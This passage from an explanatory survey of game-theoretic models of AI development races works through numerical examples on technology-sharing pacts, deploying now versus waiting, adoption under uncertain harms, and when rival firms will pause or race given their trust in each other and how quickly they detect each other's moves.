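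A single large payment does no better, since the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Letting the laggard use the leader's technology without learning how it works, for instance through an online service, would probably have the same weakness as regular payments, because the laggard's own knowledge would not grow.

For some parameter values, only cash works. The example suggests one reason. A laggard that races from far behind lowers the leader's payoff by 3.67 a period, 3.42 through the knowledge it gains and 0.25 through its failures. The laggard itself gains only 2.17 a period from racing, after its own costs. A payment of 3 a period would therefore leave both better off, while unit-for-unit sharing fails at this distance. Cash fails when the laggard's threat to race fades as the gap grows, but with α = 0.9 the payments can be sustained because even a hopeless laggard would go back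 to racing if they stopped.

*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel, 2019) studies a related bargain, in which states offer a rival concessions to give up its nuclear programme. There, too, a state wins concessions because it could become powerful. For a real AI race, it would be useful to know how quickly a laggard that stopped researching would lose the ability to start again. If it kept its staff and computers, its threat to resume might remain credible even as the knowledge gap grew, and cash would then be more reliable than Stafford and Trager's equations imply.

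### What the pact takes for granted

Racing forever is a severe punishment for a breach, and it also hurts the player that imposes it. Both sides might do better to forgive the breach and start again, but a leader that expects forgiveness has less reason to keep the pact. In the example, the leader gains 0.8 by keeping the pact at a gap of two, and 8.55 if it withholds a unit and the laggard overlooks this. A chance of forgiveness of about 9% is therefore enough to make cheating worthwhile, so the pact works only if the laggard is nearly certain to punish a breach.

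Restraint doesn't always need such a threat. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find equilibria in which firms hold back purely because of their current positions. The leader pauses when its technology is too far ahead of safety research, even while the follower races to catch up, because a disaster would end the leader's own profits. This restraint requires a high enough risk of disaster, whereas Stafford and Trager's players have to cooperate over much smaller harms.

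The model also has only two players. Stafford and Trager reply that the nuclear treaty, despite its many members, was essentially a bargain between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. They say extra players complicate matters but leave the basic strategic problems the same. That is fair for the incentive to make a deal, but enforcement is harder with more players. If one of five laggards cheats, the leader has to decide whether to cut off only that one or all five, and the others may reconsider their own restraint once somebody is racing. An offer of free technology might also tempt a state that had no plans to race to start a programme so that it could get the technology in return for stopping.

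The model also assumes that both sides can count discoveries. Stafford and Trager regard measurement as essential in practice but secondary to finding out whether a pact could work in principle. They suggest that the leader could hand over all of its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. Either would give the parties something definite to check. But they still wouldn't know how large the gap is, and in the example the pact works when the gap is two discoveries and fails when it is one or three, so rivals whose estimates differed by one discovery could disagree about whether to sign. Each player in the model also sees everything the other does, although Stafford and Trager find that some pacts still work when one side can't observe the other.

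The assumption that shared knowledge is harmless is harder to defend. Stafford and Trager defend it on the grounds that the leader has already tested what it shares, including ways of operating and regulating the technology. That argument addresses accidents better than hostile use. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models two countries that divide their resources between weapons and consumption, and that may fight over what they produce. When the leader gives the laggard a technology with both civilian and military uses, total output rises, but both countries arm more. If the gap between them is large and conflict is likely enough, the laggard would put so much of its new ability into weapons that the leader would be worse off, so the leader blocks the transfer.

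Their evidence comes from patents transferred across borders between 1995 and 2018, with sanctions as a sign of conflict. Transfers from leaders to laggards were less frequent than other transfers where there was conflict, and also where the technological distance was greater. The data can't show that fear of arming a rival was the cause, and patents are very different from advances in frontier AI. Still, the data fit the prediction that distant leaders are reluctant to share, and they suggest a reason for this reluctance that Stafford and Trager leave out. In the pact, the leader loses α/2 a period for each unit it shares, and nothing more. If sharing also armed a rival, the leader would lose more and would stop sharing at a smaller gap.

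*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, raises a different danger, that sharing could narrow the gap and draw a laggard into a race it would otherwise have avoided. The pact guards against this by never letting the gap shrink, but a real leader might misjudge how much a given technology helps its rival. The report also points out that relying on shared benefits makes a country more vulnerable if the leader withdraws them. In the model, a laggard that the leader has cut off can resume research at once, at the same cost and with the same chance of success as before. A real country that had closed its laboratories ten years earlier could not, so its threat to resume research would be weaker.

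The harm from a transfer probably depends on what the leader shares. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), which Trager co-wrote, argues that the risks of cooperating with a rival on safety research vary by area, depending partly on how far the work advances dangerous capabilities. Stafford and Trager's model has a single ladder of discoveries, each a step towards TAI, so it can't represent the difference between a safer transfer and a more dangerous one.

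The equations also leave out people outside the agreement. In the example, starting from a gap of two, TAI takes about 23.5 periods on average in a race and 25 under the pact. Each player's expected loss from failures, before discounting, falls from about 11.8 to 6.25. If outsiders suffer from failures as the players do, the pact nearly halves the harm to them and delays TAI by only about 1.5 periods. But Stafford and Trager say that for the most dangerous technologies a total ban on some research may be better for humanity than any pact, and that for very beneficial ones even a small delay could do more harm than good. The pact also guarantees that the leader wins, and a country that would fare badly under that leader might have preferred the race.

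## Deploying now or waiting to learn more

Continuing to study a dangerous technology while delaying its use is a milder remedy than a pact that ends one side's research. Stafford and Trager's two-state model doesn't include this option, but *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford and colleagues, does. In that paper's model, research is harmless and all the danger comes from deployment, so each state must decide when and how boldly to deploy.

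### Three levels of knowledge

Each of two players has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, a player below level 3 moves up one level with probability α, whatever it does. Both players see both levels, and then each either waits or deploys any version of the technology up to its own knowledge level. More capable versions are more likely to win the race, and versions close to the limit of a player's knowledge are more likely to cause a disaster.

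A "version" of a technology includes both its design and the way a state operates it. Stafford and colleagues give the example of President Eisenhower, who allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. This made a quick response more certain if communications failed, but raised the risk that someone lower in the chain of command would start a nuclear war by mistake.

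Some letters change their meaning from the earlier models:

- δ₀ is the chance that a player causes a disaster when it deploys at the limit of its knowledge (full deployment).
- δ₁ is the lower chance when it deploys one level below that limit (partial deployment).
- σ₁ and σ₂ are the chances that a version of capability 1 or 2 achieves nothing, good or bad. The more capable version fizzles less often, so σ₂ is smaller than σ₁.

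The player wins with whatever probability is left. With σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.05, δ₁ = 0.05 and δ₀ = 0.20, the options are:

| Knowledge | Deployment | Wins | Causes a disaster | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | full | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | partial | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | full | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | any | 100% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages apply to the player that goes first. If both deploy, the one with the more capable version goes first, and a coin toss decides the order if the versions are equally capable. The other player gets a turn only if the first attempt has no effect.

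A player gets 0 for winning, −1 for a disaster and −e for losing, where e is the enmity between the players and always lies between 0 and 1. Both players would therefore rather lose than suffer a disaster. They don't discount the future, and they base their choices only on their current knowledge levels, which makes the equilibria Markov-perfect.

### One choice at level 2

Suppose a player at level 2, whose rival isn't deploying this period, expects a payoff of X if the race continues. Waiting gives it X, partial deployment gives −0.05 + 0.5X, and full deployment gives −0.20 + 0.05X. The player should therefore wait if X is above −0.1, deploy partially if X is between −0.1 and −0.33, and deploy fully if X is lower. Moving from partial to full deployment raises the chance of disaster by 15 percentage points and lowers the chance of an inconclusive outcome by 45 points, so it is worthwhile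 only if continuing the race is at least a third as bad as a disaster.

A player with no rival has an X of zero, because it will eventually reach level 3 and win safely. It waits and puts nobody in danger, so all the risk in this model comes from having a rival.

Suppose that both players are at level 2, with e = 0.3 and α = 0.25, and that both deploy partially whenever they are tied. Continuing is worth about −0.19 to each. Partial deployment would be the best choice if the rival held back for one period. But because the rival also deploys partially, partial deployment yields −0.224 and full deployment −0.214. Full deployment is slightly better because it goes first, before the rival can win or cause a disaster of its own.

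### Safer technology, bolder players

Because that choice is so close, a small change in δ₀ can reverse it. If full deployment were slightly riskier, both players would choose partial deployment. Conversely, making the most powerful version slightly safer may lead both players to use it.

Safety researchers call this risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a post about a related model by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and others, compares it to the way people partly offset the benefits of seatbelts and bicycle helmets by taking more risk. Rivals developing a new technology have an extra motive to take risks because they want to beat each other.

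In their low-enmity example, Stafford and colleagues start with a leader at level 2 and a laggard at level 1. They keep the values above, with e = 0.3, and vary only δ₀. Behaviour shifts when δ₀ is near 17% and again near 20%. Solving the model at four values of δ₀ gives the overall chance that the race ends in disaster:

| Risk of one full deployment (δ₀) | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
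|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | full | full | full | 11% |
| 16% | full | full | full | 17% |
| 18% | partial | waits | full | 9% |
| 22% | waits | waits | partial | 4% |

Suppose that research cuts δ₀ from 22% to 16%. Each full deployment becomes safer, but the chance of disaster over the whole race more than quadruples. Reducing δ₀ further lowers that chance, since the players are already as bold as they can be. But even when δ₀ is just over 5%, the lowest value the example allows, the chance of disaster is about 5%, slightly higher than when δ₀ was 22%.

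In the last row, where δ₀ is 22%, the leader waits for level 3, even though the risk of *partial* deployment is the same throughout the table. It waits because it expects both players to be fairly careful if the laggard catches up, which makes being caught less of a threat.

Stafford and colleagues prove a version of this result for players who are already tied, provided σ₁ is in an intermediate range and δ₁ is low enough. The lowest possible chance of disaster then rises with δ₀ up to some threshold, where it drops to a constant. In the example, it rises to about 22% and drops to about 9%. For a race with a leader and a laggard, they rely on numerical computation instead of a proof.

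The model often has several equilibria, and the paper reports the one with the lowest possible risk. With δ₀ at 22%, there is another equilibrium in which both players deploy fully once they are tied, because each expects the other to do so. In that equilibrium, the leader deploys partially from the start, and the chance of disaster is about 10%, compared with 4% in the reported equilibrium. The published curves therefore describe rivals who settle on the safest equilibrium. Rivals who don't are in more danger than the curves show, but they also lose less from a safety improvement because they have less caution to give up.

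Lower enmity never raises this minimum risk, and enmity is the only factor in the model that always works in the same direction. Enmity also affects when safety research is useful. Bitter enemies are more likely to be deploying their most powerful versions already, so making those versions safer reduces the danger. Between milder rivals, who are still holding back, a modest safety improvement is more likely to increase the danger.

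Modeling Cooperation notes that safety research does net harm in the sister model only under restrictive assumptions about how the safety improvement works and what determines the winner of the race, and considers this outcome highly unlikely in practice. Bolder behaviour in that model usually cancels part of the benefit, or at worst all of it. The net harm in *Safety Not Guaranteed* probably arises largely because players have few versions to choose from. A player at level 2 has only two ways to deploy, so a tiny change in risk can move it from the cautious one to the reckless one. With a continuous range of versions, players would probably become bolder gradually.

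Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it makes a powerful technology much safer, not just somewhat safer. They give the example of autonomous weapons, which major militaries had refrained from fielding without human control, partly because they feared accidental escalation. A partial improvement in safety might persuade governments that such weapons were safe enough to field.

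Their other suggestion is to make the *less* powerful version safer, so that players choose it over the riskier one. In the example, this works if δ₀ is 20%. Cutting δ₁ from 5% to 3% leads tied players to deploy partially, and the chance of disaster falls from about 10% to 5%. But if δ₀ is 22%, tied players would deploy partially anyway. The only effect of the same cut is then that the leader stops waiting, and the chance of disaster rises from about 4% to 5%. So even this advice depends on knowing what the rivals would otherwise have done.

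### The laggard with something to use

Stafford and colleagues find that a race can be safer when the rivals are tied, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, rivals are most reckless when the race is close.

A laggard that will deploy anyway becomes less dangerous by learning more. At level 1, it has only one version to deploy, which is at the limit of its knowledge and carries a disaster risk of δ₀. If it reaches level 2, it can deploy a version with the same capability at the lower risk δ₁.

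Whether it does deploy depends on two things, how much it minds losing (e) and how well level-1 technology works. For the second, Stafford and colleagues use 1 − σ₁, the chance that a level-1 deployment ends the race one way or the other. Their condition multiplies the two:

- If e(1 − σ₁) is at most 2δ₁, nobody deploys before reaching level 3, and there is no danger.
- If it is above 2δ₁ but no higher than a threshold τ, the laggard waits, and a tie is riskier than a gap.
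- If it is above τ, the laggard gambles, and a gap is riskier than a tie.

The lower limit is easy to derive. If two tied players both wait for level 3, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of −e/2. A player that instead makes one partial deployment gets −δ₁ + σ₁(−e/2), which is better exactly when e(1 − σ₁) exceeds 2δ₁. The threshold τ has no such simple form, because a laggard's decision depends on everything that might happen later. The proof also assumes that δ₁ is low, that δ₀ is intermediate, and that knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough.

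To see how large the effect can be, take the values that Stafford and colleagues use to illustrate it: δ₀ = 0.11, δ₁ = 0.01, σ₂ = 0.75 and α = 0.01. Setting σ₁ at 0.86 and solving the model gives:

| Enmity (e) | Laggard at level 1 | Chance of disaster from a gap | Chance of disaster from a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.70 | waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.95 | deploys | 41% | 6.8% |

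In the middle row the tie is negligibly riskier than the gap. In the bottom row the gap is six times as risky as the tie. The laggard's behaviour changes at an enmity of about 0.79 (a τ of about 0.11).

In the bottom row, each time the laggard gets to try first, it has an 11% chance of causing a disaster and only a 3% chance of winning. It takes this gamble because it would need 100 periods on average to catch up, while the leader tries to win in every one, and because it regards losing as almost as bad as a disaster. So in this example at least, the dangerous laggard has extreme preferences. Few states would see a rival's lead in most technologies that way, though some might if they thought their survival depended on the technology.

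A laggard whose technology hardly ever works will wait to deploy it, however much it hates to lose. Stafford and colleagues note that other countries could make a race safer by helping a frustrated laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. But help that stops halfway could make a harmless laggard capable enough to deploy. The researchers warn against treating either policy as the first choice and suggest that reducing enmity or discouraging both sides from deploying may be more effective.

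The result also raises a problem for the technology-sharing pact. The pact keeps the laggard behind for good, and in this model a hostile and capable player has most reason to gamble from that position. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard can't gamble like this because it has to draw level before it can win.

That difference in how a race ends probably matters more than any single parameter. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a player can win from behind, and a version's chance of working doesn't depend on how good the rival's version is, except through the order in which they go, so close competitors gain only a little from a small advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory. In such a race, a near-tie could well be the worst position. The claim that laggards cut corners has some experimental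 support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who fell behind in a laboratory race made riskier choices.

### Learning about harm without a rival

In all of these races, the players know the risks exactly and only have to learn how to reduce them. Economists have also studied cases where nobody knows whether a technology is dangerous. Most of their models have a single decision-maker, or many firms that don't compete for a prize, so they show the value of waiting apart from the effects of a race.

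In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy that can move, sector by sector, from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to go back. Society learns about this risk just from the passage of time. In their numerical example, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20%, and if it is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster reduce the probability to about 8%, and 40 years to about 3%.

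A planner who cares about everyone's welfare should therefore adopt slowly at first and faster later. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage in a sector would be one to five times its output, and that half of the sectors using the technology couldn't switch back. If the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it adds 1.8 points, it takes almost 60. Their formula implies the following path:

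| Extra growth per year | Adoption after 20 years | Adoption after 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points | 3% of sectors | 78% of sectors |
| 1.8 points | 5% of sectors | 30% of sectors |

Surprisingly, the better technology should be adopted more slowly. This is partly because Acemoglu and Lensman make the damage proportional to the technology's power, so the failure of a faster-growing technology would do more damage. Also, when output grows almost as fast as people discount the future, most of the value lies far ahead, and a few years' delay loses little of it. But in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

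Private firms adopt too quickly in this model even though no firm is racing another, because each weighs its profit against only its own share of the damage. Firms can also adopt uses in the wrong order, for instance if the most harmful uses are also the ones that harm their owners least.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, objects that people may learn very little just by waiting. Some harms appear only when people actually use a technology, such as the effect of a social-media algorithm on its users' behavior. He calls the learning that Acemoglu and Lensman assume "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which wider adoption makes any harm more likely to be discovered.

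His model has two periods. Suppose that adoption yields a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. The probability of harm is 35%, and second-period payoffs are multiplied by 0.95. Full adoption in the first period then has an expected payoff of 1 − 0.35 × 4, or −0.4. But it also reveals whether the technology is harmful, so the planner can withdraw it if it is and continue if it is safe. The second period therefore adds 0.95 × 0.65, or about 0.62, to the expected payoff. The total is about 0.22, so the planner should adopt the technology immediately, despite the expected loss in the first period.

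This depends on being able to withdraw the technology. If adoption is irreversible, the planner has reason both to test it and to keep the test small. With the same benefit and damage, adoption breaks even at a 25% probability of harm. Without learning, a planner who puts the probability at 24% would adopt everywhere, and one who puts it at 26% would adopt nowhere. If they can learn by doing, the first should adopt in about 53% of the economy and the second in about 47%. Gans makes the general point that learning leads optimists to adopt more slowly and pessimists to adopt faster.

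So Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Gans mostly about facts, such as whether harms show up in tests and whether a society can undo what it has adopted. The answers surely vary from one harm to another. It is easier for a laboratory to test whether a model gives instructions for making a weapon than to test how the model affects schools. Learning by doing is also a poor strategy for a disaster that would kill everyone. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recommend an intermediate course, in which a regulator first chooses between immediate release and a restricted trial, and after a trial either releases the system or withdraws it.

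In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns both by scaling up a technology and as time passes. Scaling up is irreversible. The regulator knows less than the firm, but not how much less. It also doesn't know the firm's exact preferences, only that the firm puts more weight on gains relative to harms than society does. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the rule that does best in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator raises or holds as its own information changes.

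The regulator sets the cap at the speed it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using only the information it has. The firm may go slower but not faster. If a firm that is less cautious than society still stays below the cap, it probably knows something worrying, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that its restraint never leaves society worse off on average. In the worst case, the firm knows nothing extra, and the result is the same as if the regulator had controlled the technology. They also show that the cap is the only time-consistent rule with this guarantee, meaning that the regulator would always still want to apply it later. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), in which firms learn only from development, instead recommended a fixed tax up to a hard quota.

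### What a rival changes

A society on its own gives up only the benefits of deployment while it waits, and it can still use whatever it learns. A player in a race may not get to use what it learns, because the race might be over by then. In the example with e = 0.3, a lone player at level 2 waits for four periods on average and then deploys with no risk of disaster. If it has a rival at the same level, the chance of disaster is more than 5% for every value of δ₀ that the example allows.

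The rival may also cause a disaster. A player that expects this has a reason to deploy early even if it doesn't care much about winning, since a victory ends the race and removes the danger from the other side. One player's recklessness can therefore lead the other to deploy sooner, which doesn't happen in the models of a single society. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, for example, firms are careless about other people's losses, but one firm's carelessness doesn't make another adopt sooner.

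A tax equal to the damage a firm would do to others corrects that kind of carelessness, but in a race the prize would still give the firm a reason to rush. Gan (2026) makes the same distinction for AI companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each company counts only its share of the danger it adds, and it also improves its odds of winning by speeding up. Competition doesn't always remove all restraint, but it seldom makes firms more cautious. For instance, Fudenberg and Koh show in *Racing to Ruin* that rivals who can see each other clearly never stop developing earlier than a monopolist would.

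The speed limit also loses part of its justification if a foreign competitor is outside the regulator's reach. Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee relies on a firm benefiting society when it goes slower than the cap. With such a competitor, the firm's restraint may only hand the lead to somebody less careful, and the regulator's own best speed depends on what that competitor does. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, handles this by treating the rival as a deadline. The paper studies a single regulated laboratory that may reach each new capability no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival could otherwise overtake it. This keeps the problem simple but leaves out the possibility that the rival slows down when the laboratory does. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, whether waiting is safe often depends on how the rival responds.

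## Racing, pausing and what rivals can see

A rival can only respond to a slowdown that it notices. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why firms that would all like to stop might still keep going.

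Two 2026 papers, *Racing to Ruin* (July) and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September), each model two firms that build up capability. In both models, the most advanced technology creates a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm either continues at a fixed speed or stops for good. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can change its speed at any time, and safety research advances alongside capability.

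### How far two firms will go

In the July model, a firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard ends and they keep earning from what they have built. If only one stops, the hazard from the other continues. Stopping is permanent because a firm that has dissolved its teams and sold its equipment may find it too expensive to start again.

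Suppose the rival has just stopped. If another year of development would permanently raise the remaining firm's profits by 10%, it would raise the value of all the firm's future profits by 10%. A hazard of 4% a year puts about 4% of that value at risk, so the firm continues. It stops when the hazard reaches 10%. The discount rate makes no difference, because the gain and the loss apply to the same stream of profits.

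When both firms are level and can see each other, this stopping point is an upper bound on the frontier. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and then want to stop too. If it continued instead, the best it could get is for its rival to stay where it is, and even then the extra profit wouldn't be worth the hazard. The argument also works for more than two firms, because each one that stops can count on the rest to stop too.

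In the simplest version, profits are proportional to $e^{\alpha t_1-\beta t_2}$, where $t_1$ is the time a firm has spent on development, $t_2$ is its rival's, and α and β measure how much each matters. The hazard starts at $\lambda_0$ and grows at rate κ. The firms then stop at

$$t=\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{\alpha}{\lambda_0}.$$

With α = 0.10, a starting hazard of 2% a year and hazard growth of 20% a year, the firms stop after eight years, with a 33% chance that the disaster has happened by then. If the hazard starts at 4% instead, they stop after 4.6 years and the chance is 26%. The more dangerous technology is less likely to cause the disaster here because the firms stop sooner. But the upper bound is not a safe level in either case. Firms in this model care only about their own profits, and they accept a large risk of losing them.

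The lower bound is the point at which a monopolist, a firm whose rival never started, would stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from a firm's own progress, so the last active firm has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist. In the simplest version, the rival's technology doesn't affect this gain, and the two bounds are equal.

The lower and upper bounds on where firms stop differ when firms compete for market share. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms would stop at 1.0 on the technology scale if they always split the market evenly. With moderate competition for share, the lower bound is 1.9 and the upper bound is 3.5, where the hazard is nearly twice as high. In the equilibrium they compute for this case, both firms continue to the upper bound. An agreement to stop together earlier would not hold, because each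 firm would gain by continuing a little after the other had stopped.

A higher hazard moves both bounds inward, but this depends on the hazard ending when development ends. In the first version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that stays dangerous after both firms have stopped. The firms then stop only when

$$\text{proportional gain}\le\frac{\lambda'}{r+\lambda},$$

where λ′ is the speed at which the hazard is rising and $r$ is the discount rate. Take a discount rate of 5%, a gain of 10% and a hazard that rises by one percentage point a year. If the hazard is now 1%, the right-hand side is about 17% and the firms stop. If it is already 10%, the right-hand side is under 7% and they continue. Firms that already live with a serious risk have less of a future to protect, so a little more risk costs them less.

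### When a stop goes unnoticed

Now suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped makes no progress while its rival's technology improves, and the disaster can still happen. If the delay is long enough, a firm does better to race for as long as its rival does.

Fudenberg and Koh work this out for a constant hazard λ that is higher than α, so that both firms would already like to stop together. Racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

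$$\frac{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}{r\alpha}.$$

With the paper's values of r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, and time measured in years, the limit is 15 years, which is a very long delay. Since λ is greater than α, the limit is always longer than β/(rα), which is five years if the discount rate is 10% and a rival's progress matters half as much to profits as a firm's own. So slow news alone seems unlikely to keep two firms racing to ruin if each is sure that the other will stop once it finds out.

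Shorter delays cause a milder problem, a war of attrition, in which each firm would rather be the second to stop. With the same values and an average delay of one month, stopping second instead of first is worth about half a year's profit, but every month that both hold out costs each firm about 0.6 of a year's profit, so they can't hold out for long. As detection gets faster, their expected overshoot of the upper bound shrinks towards zero.

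### How much trust a pause needs

The results change when a firm isn't sure its rival would ever stop. In the last part of the model, each firm may be rational or "crazy", meaning it races whatever happens. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

With the same values, racing forever is worth 1.18 years of current profit to a firm, and stopping together is worth 10. Stopping alone against a rival that never stops is worth 0.74. If the average delay is one year, stopping first against a rational rival is worth 4.68. A firm that stops first therefore risks losing 0.44 to gain 3.50, which is a good bet if its trust is above 11%.

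The firms can also try to stop together on an agreed date. Each is then tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped. Waiting for proof keeps a firm from being left behind if its rival is crazy, but if the rival is rational, it leaves both in danger until the proof arrives. Faster detection shortens that danger and so makes waiting more tempting. This makes an agreed date harder to keep, although faster detection also makes stopping first more attractive.

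These two effects produce three zones of trust:

- **Low trust.** Every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- **Medium trust.** Rational firms may stop together at once, but racing forever is also an equilibrium.
- **High trust.** Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. The probability that two rational firms never stop is at most $(\bar\ell/\ell)^2$, where ℓ is the odds that the rival is rational and $\bar\ell$ is the odds at which this zone begins.

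The formulas give these boundaries for the example:

| Average delay | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | below 7% | 7–30% | above 30% |
| 2 years | below 9% | 9–17% | above 17% |
| 1 year | below 11% | none | above 11% |
| 6 months | below 8% | none | above 8% |
| No delay | below 5% | none | above 5% |

Two firms with 10% trust could agree to stop together if detection took two years. If it took one year, that agreement would fail and neither firm would be willing to stop first, so they would race to ruin. If it took six months, stopping first would be worthwhile. Faster detection does this kind of harm only while the average delay is longer than about 13 months, so for firms that find out within a few months, better monitoring helps.

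The trust levels required in the table are low because the example is so dangerous. With a hazard of 1, a race lasts a year on average before the disaster, so firms have little to lose by trusting. If the hazard is 0.12, with α = 0.10, β = 0.05 and r = 0.08, a firm needs more than 31% trust to stop first, even if its rival sees the stop immediately. Monitoring can't remove this requirement because it shows only what a rival has already done.

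All of this assumes that stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could start again, the upper bound would no longer hold. The threat to resume could keep a race going beyond that bound or persuade both firms to stop well before it. Their second model lets firms slow down and speed up as they like.

### Keeping pace with safety research

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed $g < 1$. The hazard depends on how far the leader is beyond the safety threshold, the most advanced capability that safety research can handle.

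A firm that races always moves at full speed. A pacing firm stays level with the safety threshold by moving at speed $g$. There is no danger below the threshold, so pacing firms move at full speed until they reach it. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety research catches up.

To compare the two, start with both firms level with each other and with the safety threshold. For simplicity, let the hazard be a constant λ anywhere above the threshold. When both firms advance by one unit, each one's profit grows by α from its own progress and shrinks by β from its rival's, so the net growth is α − β. If both pace, profits grow at $g(\alpha-\beta)$ and there is no hazard. If both race, profits grow at the full α − β but the hazard is λ. Per unit of current profit, the values are

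$$\text{pacing}=\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)},\qquad \text{racing}=\frac{1}{r+\lambda-(\alpha-\beta)}.$$

Pacing is worth more when

$$\lambda>(1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by slowing down. If $g$ is 0.5 and α − β is 0.10, they give up 5% a year, so pacing is better for both whenever the hazard is above 5%. At a discount rate of 15% and a hazard of 8%, pacing is worth 10 years of current profit and racing is worth 7.7. At a hazard of 3%, racing is worth 12.5 years.

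### Why a better outcome may not happen

That comparison takes it for granted that both firms do the same thing. To find out what they will do, α and β are needed separately. Take α = 0.20 and β = 0.10, which keeps the difference at 0.10:

| Hazard per year | Better for both firms | Markov-perfect equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | racing | racing; the firms never pace forever |
| 5% to 10% | pacing | both racing and pacing |
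| Above 10% | pacing | pacing; always racing is not an equilibrium |

The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), is the same as in the joint comparison. If pacing is better for both firms, it is also an equilibrium. A firm that breaks away gets only the value of a race, which is lower than the value of pacing, because its rival races to catch up.

The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is the hazard above which a leader would slow down even if its rival never does. If the two firms are level, slowing down alone is pointless, because the rival advances the frontier and creates the hazard anyway. But a leader at the safety threshold can hold the frontier there until its rival catches up. Until then, it loses (1 − g)α a year in growth and avoids the hazard λ. The cutoff does not depend on β because the rival advances at full speed either way.

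Suppose that the leader is ahead by one year of full-speed development, and that the hazard is 8%. With the same discount rate, the model's rules imply:

| What happens | Value to the leader, in years of current profit |
|---|---|
| Both race from the start | 7.7 |
| Leader slows until caught, then both race | 7.4 |
| Leader slows until caught, then both pace | 9.1 |

Slowing down leaves the leader worse off if the rival keeps racing and clearly better off if it doesn't. The leader has two years to find out what the rival will do, because the rival takes that long to catch up. At a hazard of 12%, the first two values become 5.9 and 6.1, so the leader slows down whatever it expects the rival to do.

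Fiercer competition makes the uncertain region wider. With α = 0.40 and β = 0.30, the difference is still 0.10 and pacing is still better for both from 5% upwards, but always racing is now an equilibrium up to 20%. So two industries could have the same joint interest in slowing down but very different chances of doing so.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because racing then adds less growth. If $g$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 5% to 2% and from 10% to 4%. When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value. More patient firms have a higher effective hazard because they care more about the dangerous years late in a race.

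Threats of punishment don't make it easier for firms to pace when the hazard is low. Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond to past behaviour, as in the technology-sharing pact, and show that firms will still pace permanently only if pacing is worth at least as much to them as racing. No punishment can leave a firm with less than the value of a race, because it can always get that value by racing. If the hazard is low and the firms discount the future enough, they race in every equilibrium that starts level with the safety threshold.

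Pacing can also come too late, because firms that would both have accepted a slowdown at the threshold may no longer accept one a few years later. Suppose that two firms are level but already above the threshold, with a hazard of 8%. If they pause, they forgo growth and still face danger until safety research catches up. In the example, they pause if this takes less than about 2.3 years and race if it takes longer. If they race, they move further above the threshold and never return to it.

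### Models that nobody outside can see

So far, each firm has seen its rival's capability immediately. In an extension of the September model, a firm keeps its newest system internal for a fixed lag before deploying it. Its rival sees the system only when the firm deploys it, and profits and the hazard depend on what the firms have deployed.

A firm that secretly switches to full speed gains (1 − g) units of capability on its rival for each year of the lag before the rival finds out. The rival then races too but never catches up, so the firm that cheated earns higher profits until the disaster occurs.

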